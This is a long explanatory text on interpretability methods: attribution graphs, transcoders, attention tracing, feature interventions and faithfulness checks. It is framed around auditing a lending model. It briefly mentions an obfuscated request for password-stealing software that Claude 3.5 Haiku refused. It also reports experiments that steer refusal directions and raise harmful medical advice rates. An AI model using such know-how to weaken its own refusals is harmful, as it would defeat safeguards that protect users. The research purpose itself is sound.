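On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and per-layer transcoders had 0.37. Even in the cross-layer graph, 39% of the influence came from error nodes. The graph completeness scores were closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. The replacement scores probably differ more because the per-layer transcoders produce longer paths. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of the influence over two steps and 41% over four. On another prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

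Errors can also make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They suggest the text was too unlike the transcoder's training data. Loan files with unusual abbreviations or badly scanned documents could cause the same problem.

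### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, the analyst ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. The analyst then prunes the edges similarly, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

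Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a prompt where the model completes the acronym for the invented "International Advanced Security Group". The pruned nodes count as errors in the score.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph is much easier to read, but it omits over 40% of the important input. The researchers chose the default thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

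Pruning is risky when the analyst is looking for a small effect. If an applicant's name accounts for 2% of the influence on a denial, spread over ten features, the default threshold may remove all ten. Before pruning, the analyst should add up the influence that starts at the name's tokens and report the total, however small.

### Grouping features and reading the graph

The nodes that remain often overlap. When Claude 3.5 Haiku's smaller research counterpart completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues combined the three features into a supernode, a group they treat as one node. Features in a supernode should affect later nodes in the same direction. In a loan graph, for example,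 a feature that lowers the margin for high debt and one that raises it for low debt should be in separate supernodes, even though both respond to the debt figure.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before running any interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

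A graph is usually easiest to read backwards from the output. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found that "say Austin" features received input from "Texas" and "say a capital" features, and that the "Texas" features received input from "Dallas". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed the intermediate step. Both routes operated at once, so the answer combined reasoning and recall.

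The diagrams in such papers are simpler than the pruned graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". A lender's report could do the same, but it should give the full graph's scores next to the diagram.

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and their published examples come from the successful cases. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An analyst who traces twenty loan decisions and presents the five clearest should therefore report the other fifteen too.

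### Why frozen attention leaves a gap

In the "missed payment" example, the edge was 0.6 because an attention head gave that part of the file a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the edge would have been 0.12. The graph includes the effect of the weight but doesn't show what determined it. If the applicant's name raised the weight on her missed payment, it would have made the denial more likely, but the graph would show no path from her name to the denial.

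Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap in a much simpler case. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show how the model picked that word. It leaves out the step that matches the second "Aunt" with "Sally", the word that followed the first "Aunt". The failure on the World War II question has the same cause.

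### Tracing the attention scores

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a way to trace the attention itself. Before an attention head computes its weights, it gives each pair of tokens a score:

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the token that receives information (the query), x_k is the residual stream at the token that supplies it (the key), and W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. If a dictionary expresses each vector as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

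term for features i and j = aᵢ aⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ)

where a is a feature's activation and f its direction. The terms, together with those for biases and reconstruction errors, add up exactly to the score. The largest terms might show that a head attended to a missed payment because a "judging reliability" feature at the answer matched a "broken promise" feature in the file.

The analyst also needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. In a transcoder graph, information can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers. With 32 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are about 39 million routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge can be split into each head's contribution. But edges through MLPs are then no longer linear,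 so they may hold only for very small changes around one input.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from the attention-score calculation in a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. On the World War II question, the heads attended more to text with "correct answer" features, especially when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Moving those features between options changed the model's answer, which supports the researchers' earlier guess about the mechanism.

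The method explains scores, but a head's attention weights also depend on how the scores compare. With two positions, one with a score of 5 receives 98% of the attention if the other's score is 1, but less than 2% if the other's score is 9. To explain why a model gave little attention to an applicant's savings, an analyst might therefore have to explain why something else in the file scored high. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter.

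Another approach adds attention to the replacement model. OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, trained sparse units to replace attention and transcoders to replace the MLPs. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could build graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Selecting an attention node shows the feature pairs that made it move information from one position to another.

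### ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method called ACC++. It starts with the components that directly affect the output and tries to identify what made each attention head attend where it did. It splits the residual stream at two tokens, the one the head attends from and the one it attends to, into the outputs of earlier components. It then splits each output along directions taken from the head's own W_QK matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ needs no replacement model or comparison case.

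The method uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on the final attention weight, which reflects the competition between positions. It then removes signals from the calculation one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and the method repeats the process for any attention heads that produced them.

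Including the competition between positions and defining the signals more narrowly made the graphs much smaller. On the repeated-name task in Gemma 2 2B, the graphs averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for the previous version of the method.

Franco and colleagues used language models to write descriptions of the signals. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted the token pairs with the strongest signal significantly better than random pairs. By this fairly lenient test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. If the share keeps falling in larger models, most edges in a graph of a modern lending model would have no reliable label.

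The ACC++ graph for the Dallas question contains details that a transcoder graph leaves out. An MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at the final word, "is", which makes a head in layer 18 attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". That head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. But ACC++ does not trace what made the MLP write the signal. It explains attention well and MLPs poorly, while a transcoder graph does the reverse, so an analyst may need both graphs.

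Franco and colleagues also found that the order of information can change the graph. GPT-2 small used different signals on the repeated-name task depending on which of the two people the prompt mentioned first. In Pythia-160M, small changes in wording mattered more. Two loan files that list the same facts in different orders could therefore have different graphs, so the analyst should keep the layout fixed when comparing applicants.

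### Building a graph with circuit-tracer

Analysts can build transcoder graphs with circuit-tracer, a free library released in May 2025. The library computes a graph from a single prompt, prunes it, displays it for labelling and runs interventions on its features (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters that have transcoders, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The smaller models run on a free online GPU or through Neuronpedia's website.

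By default, the tool traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already covers 95% of the probability. The tool can also trace the decision margin, which is better for a loan decision.

Hanna and colleagues used the tool to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B and again found "Texas" features. They multiplied these by −4 and set "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland to 10 times their original values. The top answer changed from "Austin" (44% probability) to "Sacramento" (30%). The edits were extreme, but the answer changed as the graph predicted.

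Long documents are hard to trace because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and the table of edges grows even faster. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses circuit-tracer graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, kept at most 8,192 feature nodes per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, or about a hundred words. Most loan files are much longer. An analyst can limit the number of nodes, which leaves more influence unexplained, or shorten the file. After shortening it, the analyst should check that the decision margin has stayed about the same.

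### Automating the groups and labels

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In April 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues presented *ADAG*, a system that does this automatically for graphs of MLP neurons. ADAG calculates how much each input token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output, instead of relying on texts that activate the neuron strongly. The researchers call this pair of lists an attribution profile. They found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, so a label based on nearby words can easily be wrong.

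ADAG groups neurons whose profiles are similar on both the input and output sides, so two neurons that respond to the same debt figure but push the decision in opposite directions go into different groups. A language model then writes descriptions of each group. The researchers score these descriptions the same way feature labels are scored, by how well another model can use them to predict the values in the profile.

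Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had already selected for the Dallas question. The average scores for inputs were almost equal (0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert). For outputs, the language model averaged 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers used the best of its 20 descriptions.

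They then ran the process automatically on a set of questions about state capitals, choosing only the number of groups by hand. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect on the top answers when removed individually.

A test on harmful medical advice is closer to a real decision. A hurried user with five pills left over asks which one to take next, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all of them. Without edits, 28% of the model's replies gave harmful advice. Setting a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" to zero raised this to 88%, which suggests that the group normally makes the advice safer. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint raised it to 90%. The two edits also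 raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21% and 13%, respectively.

Setting a third group to zero eliminated harmful replies, but Arora and colleagues think this group handles following instructions in general. Removing a similar group from a loan model could stop every denial without revealing anything about why a particular applicant was denied.

A simpler method may be enough for some graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and asked it to group the features. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. A graph with about 80 nodes cost 3 to 6 cents, and one with 585 nodes cost 61 cents.

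At that price, an analyst could label graphs for thousands of applications. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model pick out ten for review, and found two of those interesting. But their method ignores the edges and the position of each feature, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. A model that compares an applicant's debts with her income may do similar arithmetic, so a label such as "financial figures" could hide the step that decided the case.

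## Testing the trace by changing internal values

An attribution graph of a denial might lead from a missed payment to a "high risk" feature and then to the word "deny". Its edges describe a run that has already happened. To find out whether the denial depends on the feature, the analyst has to change the feature's value inside the model, let the run finish and measure the decision margin again. It makes sense to test the traced features as a group first, to see whether the trace has left out anything important, and then one at a time.

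### Testing the whole circuit

The faithfulness and completeness scores from the verb agreement experiment test the group. The ideal faithfulness score is 1, which means that ablating everything outside the circuit leaves the margin intact. The ideal completeness score is 0, which means that ablating only the circuit has the same effect as ablating everything. In the toy approver, {s, d} meets both conditions, but {s} fails the completeness condition because low debt can produce the approval without s.

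A random circuit of the same size provides a control. In the toy approver, {n} scores 0 for faithfulness and 1 for completeness, as expected for an irrelevant feature. In a real model, the analyst would draw many random circuits from the same layers as the traced one. If random sets of 200 neurons typically scored 0.6 for faithfulness, a score of 0.7 for the traced set would be very weak evidence for the trace.

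Both scores depend on what replaces the ablated values. Arora and colleagues used each unit's average over a dataset. That probably suits verb agreement, where the average of singular and plural sentences should favour neither verb form. It fails in the toy approver because the average applicant is approved with a margin of +1. Ablating every feature therefore leaves the margin unchanged, and both scores require dividing by zero.

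When building circuits of dictionary features, Arora and colleagues included the dictionary's reconstruction error as a unit if its attribution score was high enough. Such a circuit can score well even when much of its effect comes from model activity that can't be interpreted. A lender's report should therefore give the scores with and without the error terms.

When a score covers many applicants, the analyst should also report a 95% interval. To calculate it, the analyst draws a new sample of applicants from the original one, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the data contain several versions of each applicant's file, the analyst should sample by applicant and keep all versions of a file together, because they are likely to give similar results.

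### Installing, removing and restoring one feature

A circuit with good scores may still contain features that do nothing, so the next step is to test individual features. Che and Li use three tests, all of which set the feature to values it takes on real inputs. Two of them are interchanges between the approved applicant's run and the comparison run. Installation copies the approved applicant's value into the comparison run, and removal copies the comparison value into the approved run:

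installation fraction = (M(comparison, after the edit) − M(comparison)) / natural contrast

removal fraction = (M(approved) − M(approved, after the edit)) / natural contrast

For the third test, downstream rescue, the analyst first makes an edit earlier in the model that changes both the feature and the decision. With this upstream edit still in place, the analyst restores the feature to its original value and measures how much of the margin comes back:

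rescue fraction = (M(edited, then restored) − M(edited)) / (M(approved) − M(edited))

The installation fraction is the feature's sufficiency strength. The feature's use strength is the larger of the other two fractions, because either test alone can miss a feature that the model uses.

The toy approver shows how this happens. Installing s = 2 in the comparison run raises the margin from −3 to +1, which is the whole contrast, so the installation fraction is 1.0. Removing s from the approved run does not change the margin, so the removal fraction is 0. An analyst who ran only this removal test would wrongly conclude that the model ignores credit scores. If an upstream edit sets s and d to 0, the margin falls to −3, and restoring s alone brings it back to +1, so the rescue fraction is 1.0.

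The reverse happens in a stricter model that requires good credit and low debt together:

M = 2·max(s + d − 2, 0) − 3

This model gives the two applicants the same margins as before, +1 and −3, but the test results are the opposite.

| Test of s | Toy approver: either feature is enough | Stricter model: both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 1.0 | 0 |
| Removal | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rescue, after setting s and d to 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

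The name feature n scores 0 on both installation and removal, no matter which ordinary applicant the value comes from. However, steering n to 3 turns the approval into a denial.

### Steering compared with natural values

Che and Li (October 2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B's unknown-name feature. Strongly steering this feature raised the share of questions the model declined by 46 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5), but setting it near the top of its natural range changed the share by only 1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2).

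The two edits differed in strength and in which tokens they changed. On 400 unedited questions, the feature's median value was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7. Steering raised it to about 118 at every token from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. Setting the feature to that value at only the last token of the name raised the share by 12 points, so much of the 46 points probably came from also editing the later tokens.

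A weak result at one token could also mean that no single-token edit has much effect. To rule this out, the researchers edited a direction that separates prompts telling the model to refuse from prompts telling it to answer. They set the value along this direction to its average on the refusal prompts, again at one token, and refusals rose by 29 points (18 to 39).

They also tested another published feature, which is more active on names the model knows. Across 500 pairs of questions, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream vector at the name from the common-name run into the rare-name run raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). Nearly all of the gain therefore came from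 information in the vector that the feature doesn't capture. Copying the whole vector first is useful in a loan trace too, because if that doesn't change the margin, testing the features inside it is unlikely to be informative.

### How much of the contrast each feature carried

Che and Li then ran the interchange and rescue tests on a set of 147 dictionary features for subject-verb agreement in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. They also tested the two published Gemma features and two directions, one in Llama 3.1 8B and one in Gemma 2 2B, that separate names the model knows from names it doesn't. The table gives the fractions with their 95% intervals. The natural contrast was 7.32 logits for the agreement features. For the rest, it was the difference in how often the model declined to answer, which was 44.75 points in Llama and 27.7 in Gemma.

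| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Llama direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Gemma unknown-name feature | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
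| Gemma known-name feature | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |

The agreement features come close to the ideal on all three tests. The researchers tested them on 232 sentence pairs, using nouns that were not used to choose the features. As a control, they edited random sets with the same number of features and similar rates of activity. These edits changed the margin by only 0.28 to 0.65 logits, although the edits to the agreement features were only about twice as large.

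The Llama direction is nearly sufficient to make the model decline. Installing it raised the number of declined questions from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the 299 declined when the name really was unknown. Removing it only lowered the number from 299 to 287, so the direction looks redundant, like s in the toy approver, where something else can take over. But a redundant feature should also do well on rescue. Here the upstream edit reduced the number of declined questions by 50, and restoring the direction brought back only 13, about a quarter. That estimate rests on few answers, and it may be too low if later layers partly undid the restoration.

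The Gemma direction is more like s in the stricter model. Removing it had a large effect, but installing or restoring it alone did little, so the behavior may also depend on something else.

The results for the two published features are less conclusive than their small fractions suggest. With 148 pairs, the intervals extend to 0.34 for installing the unknown-name feature and 0.39 for removing the known-name feature. The intervals rule out either feature carrying most of the contrast at that token, but each could still carry a third of it. A lender who got a similar interval from testing a name feature on 148 pairs of applicants could not report that the feature has no effect.

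### How the edit writes a value into the model

The model does not store a dictionary feature as a number, so the analyst has to change the residual stream to make the dictionary's encoder output 15 for that feature. Many different changes would do this, which makes "set the feature to 15" an incomplete instruction.

The usual method, the decoder update, adds a multiple of each feature's decoder direction to the residual stream vector r:

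new r = r + sum of (requested value − current value) × decoder direction

Running the encoder on the new vector generally does not return exactly the requested values. For the unknown-name feature, adding one unit of the decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, so raising the reading by 10 takes about 35 units. Two analysts could report setting this feature to the same value but make edits of very different sizes, unless they rerun the encoder and report the value they achieved. Che and Li did this and scaled their single-feature edits accordingly.

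For the agreement features, they also tried an encoder-constrained update, which searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder return the requested values almost exactly. During installation, its largest average error on any sentence was less than a millionth, compared with 0.21 for the decoder update. However, it reproduced the model's behaviour less well, with an installation fraction of 0.80 rather than 0.95 and a rescue fraction of 0.56 rather than 0.88. The removal fraction was nearly the same, at 0.98.

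This happens because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, and two vectors that give the same encoder output can differ in other ways that affect those layers. The decoder update landed further from the requested values but probably changed the vector in a more natural way.

The chosen verb alone would not have shown the difference between the two updates. Installation produced the right verb on 229 of 232 pairs with the decoder update and on 230 with the encoder-constrained update. But the average error in the margin was 0.60 logits with the decoder update and 1.48 with the encoder-constrained update.

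For the two directions, the researchers set the value directly:

new r = r + (requested value − v · r) × v / ‖v‖²

Writing the same change through a dictionary's decoder would have put about three quarters of the edit outside the direction. An analyst who tests a "credit history" direction this way could be measuring the effect of changing something else.

### When later layers compensate

A removal test can make a component look less important than it is in the unedited run, because later parts of the model may respond to the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced that output with the layer's output on other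 prompts. If nothing else had changed, the logit would have dropped by about the layer's direct contribution.

The top answer's logit usually dropped by much less. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally push that logit down, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes made up for about 70% of the drop.

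Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit. A removal test on a single applicant could therefore get even the sign of an effect wrong.

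Some of this repair is a side effect of how the model rescales the residual stream before the output. The model divides the stream by a number S that depends on the stream's size. Removing a component often makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for slightly more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the head looks about 40% less important than its direct contribution indicates. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

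The same formula applies with the decision margin in place of the logit. For an applicant with a margin of +1, the first term is only 0.02, so rescaling matters much less for borderline decisions than for very confident ones.

Cancellation can also look like repair. Suppose a head adds 1 point to the margin and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 0.3. The removal test correctly measures the head's overall effect, and an attribution score of 1 would overstate it. A backup component, by contrast, contributes nothing until the edit. The analyst can tell the two apart by checking what the later component contributed in the unedited run.

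To limit these distortions, Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the rescaling factor at its original value and not replacing values with zero, which can sharply change the size of the stream. They also mention path patching, which changes what one component passes to another without changing what it passes to the rest of the model. If an analyst suspects that one component backs up another, removing both together will show their joint effect, as it does with s and d.

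Compensation is a smaller problem when the aim is only to find which components matter. It is usually incomplete, and the most important components tend to have much larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out. Components near the cut-off are the ones a search may wrongly include or leave out.

Removing a feature can also have little effect because the edit covers too little of the model. In the refusal experiment, removing the direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. If a model assesses an applicant at several points in the file, removing a feature at only one of them will understate the feature's importance.

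### Correction in ordinary runs

Layers can oppose each other even when nobody has changed a model's internal values. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to push in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). Layers further apart showed no such tendency.

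The researchers then changed the size of one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling it made the next layer's output point more strongly in the opposite direction. Removing it could make the next layer's output point in the direction of the missing contribution, as in the earlier work on compensation. They suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer uses additional context to remove the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this directly.

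If this is right, a trace may include a tentative feature that the model discards one layer later. An installed value may also have little effect because nothing in the comparison file supports it and the next layer corrects it, which would make the installation fraction too low. Patrawala and colleagues think correction may also help explain why steering has sometimes needed up to ten times a feature's highest observed value to work. Corrections were most frequent on tokens such as numbers, dates, punctuation and dollar signs, which make up much of a loan file. After editing a feature at one of these tokens, the analyst should check whether the change is still present a layer or two later.

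### When an edit opens an unused path

Interchange can also make an irrelevant direction look decisive, even though it copies only values from real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. The misleading direction combines two others:

v = (disconnected direction + dormant direction) / √2

The disconnected direction differs between the two inputs, but no later part of the model uses it. The dormant direction can change the output, but it has the same value on both inputs.

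Suppose the toy approver has a fourth feature, u, which has no effect on the margin. It is 0 for the approved applicant and 5 for the comparison applicant. Feature n is 0.5 for both, so neither u nor n explains any of the difference between their margins. Suppose also that a search for a direction that controls the decision returns v = (u + n)/√2.

The applicants' values along v differ by 5/√2. Copying the comparison value into the approved run adds this difference along v, which increases both u and n by 5/√2 × 1/√2 = 2.5. Feature n rises from 0.5 to 3, the penalty takes effect, and the margin falls from +1 to −3. The removal fraction is 1.0, even though v had nothing to do with the original decision.

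Makelov and colleagues reported such directions in GPT-2 small on the repeated-name task. Using an optimiser, they found a direction whose interchange changed the answer, in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant. They expect the problem to be common among MLP neurons because the down-projection turns many neuron activations into fewer numbers, so many combinations of neurons have no effect on later layers. They think edits to the residual stream, like those of Che and Li, are less prone to it.

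To detect the problem, they remove the part of the direction that the down-projection ignores and repeat the interchange with the rest. A large drop in the effect suggests the original edit had activated a path the model does not normally use. In the toy example, removing u leaves n, and copying n changes nothing.

The researchers who developed the search method disagreed, in Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to calling these directions illusions, and regard them as facts about how networks represent information. They also show that the check can reject a correct answer, using a tiny network from the original paper. It copies an input x to three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and computes

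output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. If x is 1 and the analyst copies in the third unit's value from a run with x = 5, the output correctly becomes 5. But part of the third unit's direction lies in a combination of units that the output weights cancel. If the analyst removes that part and repeats the interchange, the output is only 1.8, so this check would wrongly flag the third unit as misleading.

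Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. On the repeated-name task, the MLP directions changed at most 4.2% of the answers as intended, and one interchange reached only that 4.2% despite reducing the logit difference by 46.7%. A direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of the answers. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so an optimiser could easily find a direction that worked for that pair and no other.

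The reply shows that the check is unreliable, but the problem it was meant to detect remains. An analyst who trusted the direction v in the toy example would wrongly report that a name cue helped decide these two cases. A better first check is to copy the whole component. In the toy example, copying both u and n from the comparison run changes nothing, which shows that v is misleading. In the tiny network, copying all three hidden units gives the correct output of 5. This check could miss two parts of a component that the model does use but whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely in most cases. Fitting the direction on many applicants and testing it on others helps avoid the weakness in the factual recall experiment.

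### When suppressing a feature does not remove the behaviour

Removing a feature may change the model's decision but still leave other ways for the model to reach the original one. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a behaviour could return while the targeted dictionary features stayed suppressed. In one setting, the returning behaviour came mainly from the part of the activations that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct.

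An analyst can also make the opposite error to the one caused by compensation, by overstating what a successful removal test means. Suppose removing a name feature eliminates the difference in approval rates between two groups on the test files. This shows that the feature affects the decision, but a lender shouldn't promise that the model can no longer respond to names. That promise would require tests on new files and other wordings of the name, and a check on how much of the name's influence passes through the error terms.

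### States that no prompt produces

Steering raises a more general doubt because it may put the model in a state that no prompt could produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that this almost always happens under assumptions they consider realistic. A model with a limited context length has a finite number of possible prompts, and each produces one vector at a given layer and token. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering direction moves the vector off its point, and the probability of landing exactly on another is zero. This also holds when researchers compute the direction from the model's own activations, as the difference between two group averages.

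The researchers checked the result on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match at the first token. When the researchers took the closest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

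The proof covers only exact matches. A steered state could be so close to a natural one that the difference has no practical effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work. The result also can't be used to separate good edits from bad ones, because copying one feature's natural value into another applicant's run probably also creates a combination that no file would produce. In the toy approver, the comparison applicant with s = 2 looks like an ordinary person with good credit and high debt, but a real model has thousands of other features that would normally change with the credit score.

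It is therefore more useful to measure how far a value is from the feature's natural range than to ask whether the state is possible. The analyst can set the feature to several values, such as its median, its 95th percentile, its highest observed value and the value used in steering, and plot the margin at each. For the toy approver's n, the margin is flat throughout the natural range and starts to fall only above 2. The same plot would help judge any steering result, including those for mortgage approvals. If the margin changes only at values that no applicant's file has produced, the analyst has found a way to control the model's decisions, but the lender still has no evidence that the feature influenced any decision on a real file.

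## Checking whether the tracing method recovers the true mechanism

Changing a feature's value in the original model tests whether that feature affects the decision. An attribution graph also describes the steps that connect the features, and a transcoder graph takes those steps from a replacement model. The replacement model can use different steps from the original and still give the right decision on every file it has processed.

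Suppose every file used to train a replacement for the toy approver came from someone with good credit and low debt (s = 2, d = 2) or someone with neither (s = 0, d = 0). The formula

M′ = 2s − 3

gives the correct margins, +1 and −3, for all of them. A trace based on this formula assigns all 4 points of the natural contrast to credit and none to debt. There are no reconstruction errors on these files, so the graph's scores would be perfect. But for a new applicant with s = 0 and d = 2, the original model's margin is +1 and the replacement's is −3.

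M′ is not mechanistically faithful, because it doesn't reach its output by the same steps as the original model. New files reveal the problem here, but two procedures can use different steps and still agree on every possible input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list in different ways. He adds that researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. A transcoder describes how the model computes its activations, not just what they contain, and it can get the computation wrong even when its results are right. Having to match the original model's values layer by layer limits how much a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's, but doesn't rule out differences.

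### A memorised example in an absolute-value network

Olah's own example is a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on one input only. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these features. He then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds to p and outputs all of it at once:

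contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, p · x is 3 when the input is p, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature contributes exactly p. A list with a single 1 in those positions does not activate the feature. The output is correct, but the network itself does not handle p as a special case.

The feature appears because of the sparsity penalty. With this feature, the transcoder needs only one active feature to reproduce p instead of three. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often the list repeated and how strongly training penalised feature activity.

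A trace of the first output would now be wrong, because the memorisation feature makes the transcoder's first output depend on all three inputs, while the network's depends only on the first. For example, changing the third input from 1 to 0 leaves the network's first output at 1, but it lowers p · x to 2 and switches the memorisation feature off.

A transcoder trained on many copies of a specimen loan application could go wrong in the same way. But the lending model may have memorised the specimen too, in which case a memorisation feature in the transcoder would be correct. Finding such a feature therefore doesn't show whether the lending model memorised the specimen or only the transcoder did.

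### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

The two explanations of the first output have different Jacobians, which are tables of how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers, the network's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output follows its own input. With λ = 1, the memorisation feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere.

Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two models' Jacobians:

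‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

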